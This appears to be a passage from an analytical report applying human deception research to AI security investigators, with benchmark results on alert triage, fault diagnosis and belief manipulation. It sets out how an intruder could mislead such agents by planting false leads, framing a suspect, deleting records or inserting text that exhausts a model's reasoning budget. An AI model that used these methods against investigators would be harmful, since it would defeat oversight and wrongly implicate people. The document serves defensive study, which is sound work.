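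His game is mainly about misleading deception, because it has one report, which is either true or false. Ambiguity comes in only through the option to wait. The payroll example better shows how belief spreads over several explanations, but it leaves out the deceiver's choices.

Paul Moose models the two sides as systems that respond to each other's actions, with the deceiver's signals either confusing the target or misleading it. A confused target tolerates the ambiguity until waiting seems riskier than acting. This is an action threshold, but Moose doesn't put a number on it. He expects a target that wants to preserve the status quo to wait almost every time. His example is Franklin Roosevelt, who reportedly said, after moving the Pacific Fleet to Pearl Harbor in 1940, "when I don't know where to move I stay put".

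Other targets act while they are still unsure. Khrushchev didn't know whether Kennedy would attack Cuba, but withdrew his missiles once waiting seemed more dangerous than losing face. Moose thinks confusion may even make a target act sooner, so an A-type deception doesn't reliably delay the target.

For misleading deception, Moose advises the deceiver to lie less often than ordinary errors occur in the channel. If 1% of a source's messages are wrong through ordinary error, the target is unlikely to notice a slightly smaller share of lies. An intruder who plants three records among several hundred thousand is far below any such limit, so an investigator can't learn much about f by measuring how often its logs are wrong.

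## What does deception theory predict for a thorough reader that prefers one story?

The payroll calculations assumed an investigator that gives every record its proper weight. Much of deception theory is about how human targets fail to do this. Automated investigators can search far more records than a person can, so they may avoid some of these errors. But they are also prone to narrative overfitting, which means accepting links between true fragments because they make a coherent story. Writers on military deception knew this habit well in people.

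### Working with what the target believes

Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to sustain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched a small force around in view of a Union army whose commander already thought himself outnumbered. *Deception Maxims*, a study for the CIA from the early 1980s, checked the principle against Barton Whaley's database of historical cases. The deceiver achieved surprise in 106 of 110 cases (96%) when the deception fitted the target's beliefs, and in 17 of 21 (81%) when it did not.

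So deception usually worked either way, and the comparison rests on only eight failures, four in each group. Historians choose the cases they write about, so these are not a random sample. If they were, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 44. Planners may also have gone against a target's beliefs only when they saw an unusually good opportunity, which would inflate the 81%.

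Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* shows how much the choice of cases can matter. He drew 40 battles at random and found deception in 30% to 53% of operations, while earlier estimates were above 80%. His figures measure how often commanders used deception, not how often it worked.

Operation Mincemeat, part of the deception before the invasion of Sicily, succeeded even though it went against the target's beliefs. The British arranged for the Germans to find a corpse carrying false plans for an attack on Sardinia. Hitler initialled the intelligence report on the documents and immediately changed his orders. Daniel and colleagues take this as support for experiments in which people changed their minds most readily when they received a lot of contrary information at once.

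*Deception Maxims* also advises planners, where possible, to reduce ambiguity and make the target more certain of a particular falsehood. Under this maxim, adding false alternatives is useful mainly when the target already holds several pieces of the truth. An investigator that can search hundreds of thousands of records probably holds several. If the maxim is right, the better an investigator searches, the more reason an intruder has to choose A-type deception over M-type. But the maxim is advice, and the figures on surprise don't test it.

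Applying Magruder's principle to an automated investigator requires knowing its initial expectations, which presumably come from its training, its instructions and the wording of the alert. If it expects most alerts to be harmless, the easiest false story to sustain in triage is that nothing was wrong and the payroll export was the monthly backup. Framing the clerk should be harder, because nothing implicated her before the investigator read the planted records.

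An agent that expects attacks would be a different target. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who contributed an essay to the 1980 volume, considers the staff of watch offices, who watch for signs of an enemy attack, extremely hard to confuse or to persuade that no attack is coming, because they have rehearsed the attack so often. He suggests that the deceiver first provoke several false alarms, so that the staff trust the next one less.

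### Consistent evidence and complete evidence

Heuer attributes Magruder's principle to people's tendency to see what they expect to see. In one experiment he describes, people watched a blurred picture of an ordinary object, such as a fire hydrant, slowly come into focus. Those who started with a more blurred picture needed a sharper one before they could recognise it, apparently because they had guessed wrong early on and kept fitting new detail to that guess. Intelligence analysts are in much the same position, since they start early and get their evidence in small pieces. The simple investigator that Eilertsen and his co-authors built is too, since it starts from a two-word alert and carries its findings into the next round of searches.

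People also prefer consistent evidence to complete evidence. In another experiment, people predicted students' class standing from first-year grades. They made almost the same predictions from a single B as from an A and a C, but were far more confident in the prediction from the single B, even though one grade is less evidence than two.

Gaps in the evidence attract little attention. Experimenters showed car mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with three of the main branches missing. The mechanics should have counted all the cases from those branches under "other problems", but they counted only about half. Heuer concludes that a deceiver has less to fear from omissions than from errors.

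Warnings don't remove these habits. People who knew that some playing cards in a test had the wrong colours still identified those cards more slowly and less accurately than normal ones. A warning can make things worse, because a target who expects deception can dismiss any awkward fact as planted, as Stalin did with the true warnings before Barbarossa. Whaley examined ten windfalls, cases in which apparently priceless information fell into an opponent's hands. The targets believed all five of the false ones and dismissed four of the five genuine ones. Heuer (1981) says in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach* that targets' ability to explain away evidence generally cancels the risk that leaks pose to a deceiver.

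Heuer limits the point about warnings to deceptions that reinforce what the target already believes. The target does better to ignore new evidence and keep his old view when the deceiver wants to confuse him or change his mind. Elsewhere, Heuer says that psychological biases favour a deceiver who only wants to create doubt. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless stubborn targets are rarer than he implies. Keeping the old view also helps only if it was correct, and an investigator opening a new case may have only a first guess.

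### Using the story as a test

In another essay in the volume, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin agrees that people turn whatever they see into stories. As evidence he cites a film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. One viewer described two men fighting over a frightened girl, who escapes with the second man while the first is "blinded by rage and frustration". Sarbin wants to use this habit to detect deception. The analyst would imagine the plot the opponent might be acting out, work out what else would then have to be true, and compare that with the observations.

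He prefers plots to statistics because great deceptions are unique. If a certain kind of deception has worked in 70 of 100 past cases, a commander still doesn't know whether the case in front of him is like the 70 or the other 30, and he may lose an army if he guesses wrong.

Sarbin's own research gives reason to doubt his proposal. In one study, a formula used an aptitude score and school rank to predict students' college grades, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the actual grades. For psychologists who also had an interview, more test scores and an autobiographical form, the correlation was 0.35. That difference could have been chance, but Sarbin reports that 40 years of similar comparisons had never favoured the experts. Having more material, and the freedom to combine it into a picture of the person, had not improved their judgement. The uniqueness of a deception may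 be a reason not to use a formula, but it doesn't show that a good story would do any better. Sarbin presents his proposal as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Heuer therefore treats coherence as the weakness a deceiver exploits, while Sarbin uses it to detect deception. Sarbin also quotes the physicist R. V. Jones, who worked in British wartime intelligence, on why this test might fail. According to Jones, a good hoax gives the victim a false picture that is "temporarily consistent by any test that he can apply to it".

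The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "coherent" can mean that the records already collected agree with one another or that the story's other consequences turn out to be true. In the payroll case, the three planted records agree because the intruder arranged it, so their agreement isn't evidence against the clerk. But if she did it, she must also have been near a computer at the time, and the file must have gone somewhere she could access, and nobody has checked either. Sarbin's test is useful if the investigator looks for these things in records the intruder couldn't write. If the investigator only asks whether the records it already has are consistent, it is making the mistake Heuer describes.

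Even a confirmed consequence of an explanation may be weak evidence for it. A login with the clerk's password fits her guilt and a stolen password equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. People often count a record as support for their favourite explanation when it fits the rivals just as well, so Heuer recommends writing down several explanations and asking which evidence distinguishes them.

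### Can a wide search break a false story?

Thoroughness should help against M-type deception, because a single fact may be enough to expose a frame-up. Suppose the investigator finds the clerk's flight booking in records the intruder couldn't reach, and the booking is 100 times less probable if she is guilty than if anyone else is. After the three planted records, the true explanation had a probability of 0.05. The booking raises it to 0.68, which is enough to name the outsider under the earlier 0.6 threshold.

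Wartime experience gives this prediction some support. In Britain, the deception planners controlled the whole German spy network, so the Germans' sources confirmed one another. In the Mediterranean, independent German agents kept sending their own observations, and Daniel and colleagues judge that this made deception harder and less precise. An investigator with access to many independent sources would be closer to the Germans' position in the Mediterranean.

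The contrary prediction is that a wide search will collect more support for the false story. One Allied expert estimated that a deception should be 80% to 90% true, so an investigator who checks its details will find most of them correct. In Daniel and Herbig's account, each confirmation makes the target more willing to ignore or explain away the few details that don't fit, which are often the ones that matter. Allied planners also assumed that an enemy would not act on a report until at least one other source had confirmed it, and an intruder who knows this will plant the second source as well.

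A preference for one story makes this worse if it affects what the investigator searches for. After reading the planted records, the investigator might search for everything under the clerk's name around the time of the theft and find the rest of the planted evidence. The flight booking could be in a travel system that the investigator has no reason to open. The investigator might also stop searching, because at 93% confidence the case looks finished.

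An experimenter could distinguish these predictions by giving the same agent more searches while leaving the planted evidence unchanged. If thoroughness protects the agent, it should find the contradicting booking more often and blame the clerk less often. If thoroughness reinforces the false story, the agent should keep blaming her, with growing confidence and a longer list of supporting records. The search log would also show whether the agent found the booking and explained it away, as Heuer's account of explaining away predicts, or never looked for it, as his account of missing evidence predicts.

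Close reading may itself lead an investigator to suspect deception where there is none. Sarbin describes experiments in which people watched somebody's behaviour and divided it into large or small units. A man waving goodbye to a woman in a taxi looks natural as one event, but if the observer notes each movement of his hand and hat, the man seems to be acting deliberately, and Sarbin thinks the observer is then more likely to suspect deception. Heuer adds that almost any evidence can fit a theory of deception once somebody has suggested it. An investigator that studies every field of every record might therefore conclude that someone had framed a clerk who really did steal the data. To detect this error, the experimenter would need cases in which the obvious suspect is guilty.

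### Can a wide search settle a confused case?

In the A-type version of the payroll case, a thorough investigator could clear the three innocent suspects one by one, but it would need more evidence than it would against the frame-up. Suppose there is one record as strong as the flight booking for each innocent suspect. Clearing the first raises the probability of the truth from 0.32 to 0.41, clearing the second raises it to 0.58, and clearing the third raises it to 0.98. Only then does it pass the threshold.

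If the investigator has an 80% chance of finding each of these records, independently of the others, it will find the clerk's booking and defeat the frame-up 80% of the time, but will find all three clearing records only 51% of the time. By this calculation, a thorough reader resists M-type deception better. However, uncertainty gives the investigator a reason to keep searching, while confidence in the clerk's guilt may make it stop early or search too narrowly. If that lowers its chance of finding her booking below 51%, the result reverses.

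A single record can settle either case. If a record is 100 times more probable under the true explanation than under any other, it raises the probability of that explanation to 0.98 after A-type deception and 0.85 after M-type deception.

An investigator also has an advantage over a general because it often arrives after the event. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), a deceptive traveller must eventually reach its real goal, so someone who sees the whole path knows what that goal was. Logs can preserve an intruder's whole path, unless the intruder has altered them or has not yet reached its goal.

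The opposite prediction for A-type deception is that a thorough reader will pursue every false alternative. Daniel and colleagues point out that a threat can take up the target's time even if he suspects it is false. A human analyst with an hour to spare may drop two of the four suspects on instinct. An agent that can run hundreds of searches may investigate all four and find something odd about each, since most employees have logged in at a strange hour or copied a large file at some point. Each oddity then leads to more searches.

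The preference for one story could end the investigator's indecision, but at some risk to accuracy, because it may choose the suspect who makes the best story. If the truth has a probability of 0.32 and each rival has 0.23, an investigator that always chose the most probable explanation would be right, but one that chose in proportion to these probabilities would be wrong 68% of the time. When it was wrong, the intruder would have achieved the result of an M-type deception by planting an A-type one, without having to decide whom to frame.

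If the agent were successfully eliminating suspects, its list would shrink and its answers would be correct more often as it searched more. If it were chasing every alternative, it would use the extra searches on innocent suspects and take longer to reach a verdict, or reach none, without becoming more accurate. If it were settling for the best story, it would answer quickly and confidently but name different culprits when the experimenter reran the case or reordered the records.

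## How do automated investigators fare when evidence is scattered and explanations multiply?

Researchers have mostly tested automated investigators on intrusions and system faults in which nobody planted false evidence, so the results don't directly measure resistance to either kind of deception. They do show how widely the agents search and what they do when several explanations fit the evidence, and an intruder could exploit both.

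### How thorough are these agents?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, broke into ten cloud computers and copied their disks. They gave the copies, along with alerts from each computer's security software, to agents running on 23 models. The agents had to report what the intruder had done and plan the repairs. Only 30% to 40% of the attack actions had triggered alerts. The rest changed files or settings silently, so an agent could find them only by searching the disk.

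The agents reliably found what the alerts pointed to, but they often missed changes that triggered no alert and rarely searched the whole computer. No model produced a complete account and repair plan for any of the ten computers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79% of the points for detection and 66% for repair plans, though it refused to work on one computer. On average, the models scored 75% for finding the intruder's files, programs and network addresses, but only 59% for finding persistence mechanisms, which are changes that let an intruder back in after a restart or a clean-up.

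This is still thorough compared with older tools. A conventional scan of the same disks scored 44% for the intruder's files, programs and addresses, and 2% for persistence mechanisms. The exact scores warrant some caution because three of the competing models also did the grading.

Some of the simulated intruders had disguised their changes or removed traces, but none had left evidence implicating someone else. So the test covers hiding and destruction, not A-type or M-type deception. One attack in which the intruder removed traces was still the easiest of the ten to investigate, apparently because the models' training had already covered the security flaw involved.

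Tsegai and colleagues used a test they call ALERT-BENCH to study the narrower job of alert triage. They replayed four days of recorded company activity, including a real attack sequence, and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack. An agent started with one alert, searched the surrounding records and either dismissed the alert or passed it to a human analyst.

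They compared five ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The simplest agent made up to three searches and then answered. A step-by-step agent chose each search after reading the last result, and a voting system took the majority verdict of three such investigations. The other two agents investigated and then reviewed their own answers, one by criticising its conclusion and the other by writing questions for itself to check.

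Every approach dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The simplest agent did best and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), about 5,000 per alert compared with 33,000 for the worst. Two agents reviewed their own decisions, and this made their results worse. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132.

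At least one approach caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so the evidence was usually available. Such a high miss rate is also avoidable, since a redesigned system called AIDA missed only 3.1% with the same model.

### When a search finds nothing

Many of the errors in ALERT-BENCH came from searches that returned no records. When all of an agent's searches came back empty, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6% of them, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. This gap may be partly because attacks that leave few related records are also harder to recognise. But the agents didn't search noticeably harder before dismissing an alert than before passing it on, even though a dismissed alert may never get a second look.

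An empty search is usually weak evidence that an alert is harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search would come back empty for 70% of real attacks and 90% of harmless alerts. The likelihood ratio for an attack is then 0.78, so an empty result lowers a 50% probability of attack only to 44%. A second, independent empty result lowers it to 38%. An agent that closes the case at that point is treating its failure to find an attack as if it meant there was none.

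Nobody planted false evidence in this test, but an empty result would look the same to the agent if an intruder had deleted the records. Deletion could therefore have the effect of misleading deception, with the agent confidently reporting that the payroll export was harmless, even if the intruder hadn't framed anyone.

When someone else has already searched the logs, models tend to make the opposite mistake and describe harmless activity as an attack. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models selected log records from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some with only ordinary activity. Several models were good at spotting stolen data, but in the other tasks models often made this mistake. Unusual names or large amounts of activity seemed to make it more likely.

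An agent investigating the payroll theft might therefore dismiss the alert if its searches fail, or find something suspicious about every employee if they succeed.

### Clues in different places

An investigator clearing a suspect often has to combine records from different systems, such as a login in one and a flight booking in another. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (Tacheny, 2026) tests this skill on an invented telecoms network. The agents worked from a digital twin, here a map of the network's services and machines with technicians' notes attached. They had to name the faulty machine, the type of fault and exactly the notes that proved it. Tacheny ran four models ten times each on nine scenarios.

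In three of the scenarios, one note among several routine ones identified the cause. Another three required the agent to combine several notes. In one of these, a database and another machine shared a rack with a faulty power unit, and the agent could explain the failures only by combining the notes on where each machine stood. The remaining three scenarios placed the decisive note among distractors.

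| Model | One decisive note | Clues spread over several notes | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 63% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 27% | 70% |

The table gives the share of completed runs in which everything was right. All four models did worse when they had to combine clues, but the drop for Opus 4.7 is slightly misleading. It named the right machines and the right type of fault in all 90 runs. It lost points only because in three runs it also cited notes about healthy racks that it had used to rule out alternatives, which many people would consider good practice.

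The weaker models' scores may depend heavily on single scenarios, since each group had only three. Haiku's 63% could come mostly from the faulty rack, the only case with two machines to name. The agents also had instructions to read the notes on every machine, so the test measured how well they combined clues but not whether they would have looked for them on their own.

The good results with distractors are only weak evidence that agents would resist A-type deception, because these distractors were easy to rule out. In one scenario, a service became slow on a Friday evening because of a storage change made that afternoon. The notes also mentioned a memory leak fixed two months earlier and a login attempt from the previous quarter. The dates alone were enough to reject these false leads, whereas an intruder would take care to plant leads with dates that fit the incident.

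The results with scattered clues probably matter more for A-type deception than for a frame-up. Clearing three suspects takes more records than clearing one, so a model that is bad at combining records should do worse against A-type deception. The difference may be small for Opus 4.7.

### Loud signals and early stops

An agent may also settle on the wrong explanation even when it has access to all the relevant records. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examined 5,000 investigations of faults in a train-booking application. The application consists of many small services that call one another, so a fault in one often produces errors in another. The agent has to distinguish a faulty service that shows few errors from an affected service that shows many.

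Lu and his co-authors examined one agent's failures across 500 cases. The agent blamed the wrong service 50 times when running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 times on Qwen3.5-Plus, a cheaper Chinese model. In 42% of the Sonnet failures and 33% of the Qwen failures, it relied on the most prominent signal without checking whether it was a cause or a symptom. In 28% and 35% respectively, it kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it, much as Heuer's account of human analysts would predict. Some failures could include both mistakes.

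These percentages make the problem look worse than it is because they count only failures. Failures that involved trusting the loudest signal made up about 4% of all cases with Sonnet and 7% with Qwen. The agent also treated a service's silence as a sign of health in 30% of the Sonnet failures and 44% of the Qwen failures, which resembles what happened with empty searches in alert triage.

In an example from a different system, a disk fault in the storage layer slowed down an online shop. The agent focused on an advertising service that was always noisy and never examined the storage. Nobody had created that noise to mislead the agent, but an intruder could create similar noise to divert attention from the payroll server, and the agent would have no obvious way to tell the difference.

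*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in eleven models. The researchers caused 754 faults in two applications and saved the diagnostic tools' output each time, so that every agent could query the same evidence. In the failed investigations they read, some agents blamed the noisiest component, while others found one abnormal part and stopped before checking competing explanations. The researchers chose these investigations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either mistake is.

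Agents also sometimes stopped too early when they had the right answer. GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it in 33% of cases on one application and 29% on the other. Wang, Yu and their co-authors checked 100 such investigations from three models. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing where it came from. In 22, the evidence didn't rule out other explanations. In the other five, the agent had proved its answer in a way that the scoring didn't count.

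Guessing from a revealing error message works well for natural faults, because nobody has a reason to fake the message. If an intruder plants the message, guessing this way leads the agent to the wrong answer. Accuracy on natural faults therefore probably overstates how well these agents would resist M-type deception.

*Cloud-OpsBench* came closest to testing natural ambiguity with a group of hard faults in which different causes could produce the same slowdown. On the larger application, GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 88% of the easy faults and none of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on the hard faults, correctly diagnosing 29%. Ambiguity may not be the only reason for the low scores, since the agents also had to locate these faults among 41 services, many of which looked healthy.

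Neither study can show whether ambiguous evidence would leave an agent undecided, because agents had nothing to gain from abstaining. Wang, Yu and colleagues counted a missing answer as wrong, and Lu and colleagues told every agent to name a culprit at the end. Under such rules, an agent faced with the four payroll suspects would have to accuse someone.

### Several right answers and some false ones

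Research on question answering comes closer to comparing the two kinds of deception. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions whose documents disagree for different reasons.

One question concerns Michael Jordan's year of birth. A document about the basketball player correctly gives 1963, and one about a professor of the same name correctly gives 1956. A third document gives 1998, which is false, and a fourth is irrelevant. The model should report both true years, explain that they belong to different people and leave out the false one.

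Each question has one to three right answers, each supported by one to three documents. The researchers added as many as two false documents per question, made by replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and as many as two irrelevant documents. The best existing method they tried, using Llama 3.3 70B, got exactly the right answers to only 32.6% of the questions. All the existing methods did worse as the support for the different answers became more uneven.

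Ambiguity in RAMDocs differs from A-type deception because both Michael Jordans' birth years are true, so the model should keep both. Only one explanation of the payroll theft is true. A model that had learned to report every well-supported answer would name all four suspects, which is better than accusing the clerk but is also what an intruder using A-type deception wants. A model that had learned to report only the best-supported answer would leave out one of the Michael Jordans, and in a frame-up it would accuse the clerk.

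The false documents are a mild form of M-type deception because the researchers changed one detail in at most two documents per question and didn't build a false story around it. The overall score also combines the damage from ambiguity with the damage from falsehood.

The order of the documents is another problem. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a correct document comes first in 476 of the 500 sets, while the irrelevant ones mostly come last. A model that relied on the first document would therefore have an advantage. In a real intrusion, the planted record may well come first, especially if the intruder arranged for it to trigger the alert.

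Newer models make a different mistake with conflicting documents. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on examples from RAMDocs. When a model directly judged which passages to remove so that the rest agreed, it tended to remove too many. An investigator that does this might throw out the flight booking along with the planted records.

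In work by Cattan and colleagues, cited in *Architecture Matters* (2026), telling models what type of conflict their documents contained raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points. An automated investigator can't be told this in advance, because part of its job is to find out whether a clock error, a coincidence or a forgery made two records disagree.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguity also makes models produce more false statements, not just fewer true ones. *MRAG-Suite* (2025), a test of systems that answer from pictures as well as text, compared 200 ambiguous questions with 200 clear ones. The rate of correct answers fell from 23.5% on the clear questions to 17.6% on the ambiguous ones, and the rate of hallucination (statements the sources don't support) rose from 49.2% to 58.7%. With so few questions, chance could explain the fall in correct answers and perhaps the rise in hallucination.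 The ambiguity came from the wording of the questions, so this is at most a hint about how models would treat ambiguity created on purpose.

### Decoys that an agent can skip

Defenders also plant false evidence, usually as bait for intruders. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tried this on language-model agents attacking a mock service full of invented records. In this setup the defender deceives an attacking agent, the reverse of the payroll case.

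In an exploratory test, the service contained decoys, such as a backup file with a fake access key, and a debugging page that leaked a real key. The agent ignored every decoy, took the real key and copied the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran the test only once with each of two sets of decoys, and the outcome was the same both times.

The bait worked much better when the agent could hardly avoid it. Ghifiardi replaced the real key on the debugging page with a fake one. In 19 of 20 sessions, a small model used the fake key and the system cut off its access. But closing the debugging page also stopped the agent in all 20 sessions, so the bait did not prevent any extra thefts.

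This suggests that false leads matter only if the agent looks where they are planted. Records planted to implicate the contractor have no effect in a log the agent never opens, but they would be hard to miss in the payroll server's own log. An A-type deception might take more work to arrange than a frame-up, because the intruder has to get the agent to see several false leads instead of one.

The comparison with an investigator is loose, though, because an attacking agent learns at once whether a key works and can stop searching when one does. An investigator gets no such confirmation when it names a culprit, so it should keep checking other leads even after finding a promising one.

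In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions. It went to the debugging page anyway, used the fake key it found there instead of the correct one, and lost its access. This was one agent in one run, on a small model. Still, investigators might make the same error if they give more weight to what they discover than to what they already knew.

### What each lead costs

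Every plausible lead that an A-type deception adds makes the investigator run more searches and take more time. The search results also fill the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

Suppose clearing a suspect in the payroll case takes five searches and the agent may make 20. If the intruder has framed the clerk, clearing her leaves 15 searches to find the outsider. If the intruder has implicated the clerk, the contractor and the administrator, clearing all three leaves five, and clearing a fourth innocent suspect would leave none.

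Agents often stop well before they reach the limit. Wang, Yu and colleagues allowed 20 steps in their main experiments. They later allowed 50 searches, but GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, still made only about 7 per case on the smaller application and 10 on the larger one when it worked step by step. Its accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than with the smaller allowance. This is close to a direct test of giving the same agent more searches, although it included no planted evidence. It suggests that a higher limit alone does little if the agent decides for itself when it has finished.

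The software around the model made more difference. The same researchers connected GLM-5.1 to Codex, a coding-agent program that manages the model's searches and context.

| GLM-5.1 | Searches per case | Tokens per case | Complete evidence | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, smaller application | 7 | 55,000 | 68% | 81% |
| Codex, smaller application | 12 | 126,000 | 83% | 86% |
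| Step by step, larger application | 10 | 129,000 | 38% | 55% |
| Codex, larger application | 17 | 205,000 | 81% | 67% |

So agents can be considerably more thorough than they usually are, and the extra work helps on natural faults. The completeness of their evidence improved much more than their accuracy, because many of the earlier answers had been correct guesses. Guesses should fail more often against planted evidence, so complete evidence might matter more there. However, more effort doesn't always help. OpenCode, a rival program, used 361,000 tokens per case on the larger application and got only 63% right.

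In the study by Lu and colleagues, unsuccessful investigations took longer than successful ones. With Sonnet, the agent they examined most closely used about 38 rounds of searching when it failed and 31 when it succeeded. With Qwen, the figures were 51 and 43. Difficult cases take longer and fail more often, so the extra searching may not have caused the failures. But following one false lead after another would produce the same pattern.

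Those investigations cost about $0.21 each with Qwen and $4.64 with Sonnet, at list prices. A company can easily afford either for a serious break-in, but spending as much as the Sonnet agent did on each of 10,000 daily alerts would cost about $46,000 a day. Triage agents therefore have to use far fewer tokens. The best agent in ALERT-BENCH used about 5,000 per alert, while the Sonnet agent used almost 1.5 million per fault. With so few tokens, a triage agent can't follow four leads very far. It has to guess or pass the alert to a human, and an intruder who can produce many confusing alerts could keep the humans busy too.

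An intruder can also attack the investigator's budget directly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Shield to Target* that planted text can make a reasoning model do many times its normal work and greatly delay its verdict. Like the flood of printer errors, such text takes up the investigator's time without adding a suspect, so it isn't A-type deception.

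## What happens when the evidence points to one false conclusion?

An intruder who wants to frame somebody may not need to forge anything. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models only true statements, selected and arranged to suggest claims that the statements didn't establish. Most of the models accepted most of the claims. The researchers call this error narrative overfitting. Their experiment is close to a large test of M-type deception, although the evidence was social-media posts instead of telemetry.

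### True fragments and a false story

The researchers used Twitter posts about six news events, including the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, the siege of a café in Sydney and the crash of a Germanwings airliner. The posts came from an existing dataset that labels them as true, false or unverified. The researchers took 4,950 factual items as evidence and 1,090 rumours as the claims that the evidence was meant to suggest.

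GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025, built each story in three roles. As the writer, it chose true items and drafted an account that made the rumour plausible without stating it as fact. As the editor, it split the account into a series of short posts. As the director, it checked the posts against the original records, rejected anything the records didn't support, and sent drafts back if they didn't suggest the rumour strongly enough.

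One rumour was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer killed in the Charlie Hebdo attack, was its first victim. The posts said he was there when the attack began, and later that he had died. Neither fact shows who died first, but a model inferred that he did and accepted the rumour. In the Sydney case, a count of 13 people appeared among reports about hostages, and a model took it to be the number of hostages.

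Each model first read the posts without knowing the rumour, then reported what it thought had happened and how confident it was. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. They ran this five times for each rumour on 14 models.

| Model | Rumours accepted |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 91.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 79.2% |
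| GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% |

Each new Claude model in the table did better than the one before. Size had no consistent effect. The largest GPT-4.1 model resisted best in its family, but among the Qwen2.5 models the smallest did. The newest of the 14 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but nobody has run this test on them.

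In a separate check on 158 of the rumours, three small models endorsed 6% to 20% of them without the posts and 57% to 89% with them, so memory of old rumours alone doesn't explain the results.

Confidence matters too, because an investigator that is unsure can abstain. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, GPT-4.1 accepted the claim in 77.1% of runs, and in nearly all of those (73.7% of all runs) it had given its earlier report a confidence of at least 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the claim in 52.6% of runs, but it both accepted the claim and had that much confidence in its earlier report in only 20.6%. A company that acted only on reports with a confidence of 0.8 or more would have avoided acting on most of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors, but hardly any of GPT-4.1's.

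These rates probably overstate how often a model would reach the false conclusion by itself. The researchers' question named the rumour, and the model could answer only "true" or "false", so it could not say that the evidence was insufficient. Some rumours were unverified rather than false, so a model that accepted one went beyond its evidence but may have been right.

The effective number of rumours may also be much smaller than 1,090. For the rumours about Vladimir Putin's disappearance from public view, ten of the 14 acceptance rates are exact multiples of 1/30. Six rumours with five runs each would give that result, but the dataset lists 126 rumours for the event. With so few distinct claims, the ranking of models with similar scores means little.

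### Does more reasoning or a second opinion help?

Asking two small models to reason step by step didn't make them less likely to accept such stories. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, acceptance rose from 67.8% to 70.9% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 74.9% to 81.7% in DeepSeek-R1 7B. These increases are modest and come from one event, so they are weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse. Reasoning gives a model no new evidence. It may expose a missing link, but it may also produce reasons why the link should exist.

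GPT-4.1-mini was most likely to accept a rumour when the series of posts was intermediate in length, and less likely when it was very short or very long. Longer series may contain more material that doesn't fit the rumour, or they may simply dilute it. Hu and colleagues can't tell which, because the content varied with the length. The model also couldn't choose how much to read, whereas an automated investigator can stop searching just when the story is most convincing.

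Taking the majority verdict of five runs didn't help much either. The majority accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge model given the posts and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 14B, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an analyst, so a stronger judge might reject more.

Voting corrects errors only when most of the voters are right. If five analysts each had an independent 72% chance of accepting a rumour, the majority would accept it 86% of the time, more often than a single analyst would. In the experiment, the vote did about as badly as a single analyst, probably because the five runs tended to fail on the same rumours. All five had read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence, just as three records from one forged login session are not. A company that ran its investigator five times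 on the same evidence would be wrong to treat agreement as confirmation.

Making the stories persuasive took several steps. On the Charlie Hebdo rumours, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, compared with 69.7% without the editor, 63.5% without the director's revisions, and 26.8% when a single prompt did everything. The versions also used different numbers of model calls, so the figures don't isolate the value of each step, but they suggest that a hasty frame-up would fail much more often than a careful one.

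### What happens when one fragment is missing?

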